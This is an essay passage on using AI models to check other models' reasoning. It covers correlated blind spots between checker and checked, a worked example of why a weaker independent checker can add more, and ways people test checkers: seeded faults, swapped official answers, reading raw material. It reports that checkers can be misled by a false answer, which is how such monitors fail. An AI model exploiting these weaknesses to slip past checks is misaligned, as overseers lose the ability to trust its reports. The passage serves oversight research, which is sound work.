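There is good evidence that stronger models make better checkers. OpenAI's judges improved from o1 to GPT-5. When readers in the physics experiment had no official answer, the weakest scored about 0.53, barely better than guessing, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.84. Most people couldn't find the errors in those solutions.

The objection is that somebody then has to check the stronger model's reasoning, and if another model does that, it needs checking too. Results from Yeadon and colleagues give this objection some force, because their best readers were also easy to mislead with a false official answer. Results from Goel and colleagues also support it, because a stronger checker may share more blind spots with the model it checks.

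A weaker checker can therefore be the better addition. Suppose a first checker misses 20 of 100 faults. A strong second checker misses only 10, but 9 of those are among the first checker's 20, so together they miss 9. A weaker one misses 30, but its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, so it would miss about 30% of the 20, and together they would miss about 6. The bank would do better with the weaker checker, though it could only know this by comparing which faults each checker missed.

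People can sometimes confirm what a checker finds without following its reasoning. In one run, Anthropic's investigator agent used tools that read a model's internals and hypothesized that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then tested this by questioning the model. A person could ask the same questions without understanding how the agent arrived at the hypothesis, so that finding needs no further checker. But people can't confirm a report that the checker found nothing in the same way.

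For those reports, people have to rely on the checker's track record. They can give it work with known faults mixed in and count its misses and false alarms. They can also ask it to name the faulty step, which is harder than saying that something is wrong. Even when given the official answer, the AI readers in the physics experiment flagged a flawed solution and identified the right step only 38% of the time. People can also change the official answer without changing the argument, as Yeadon and colleagues did. If the verdict changes too, the checker is relying on the answer as well as the argument. People can also read some of the raw material themselves, as Bowman did when the summaries proved inadequate.

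All of this takes time and some knowledge of the subject, but much less than following every argument the checker reads. It also depends on faults that people can already recognise, so a checker could catch all of those and still pass every refusal that came from the spending rhythm.
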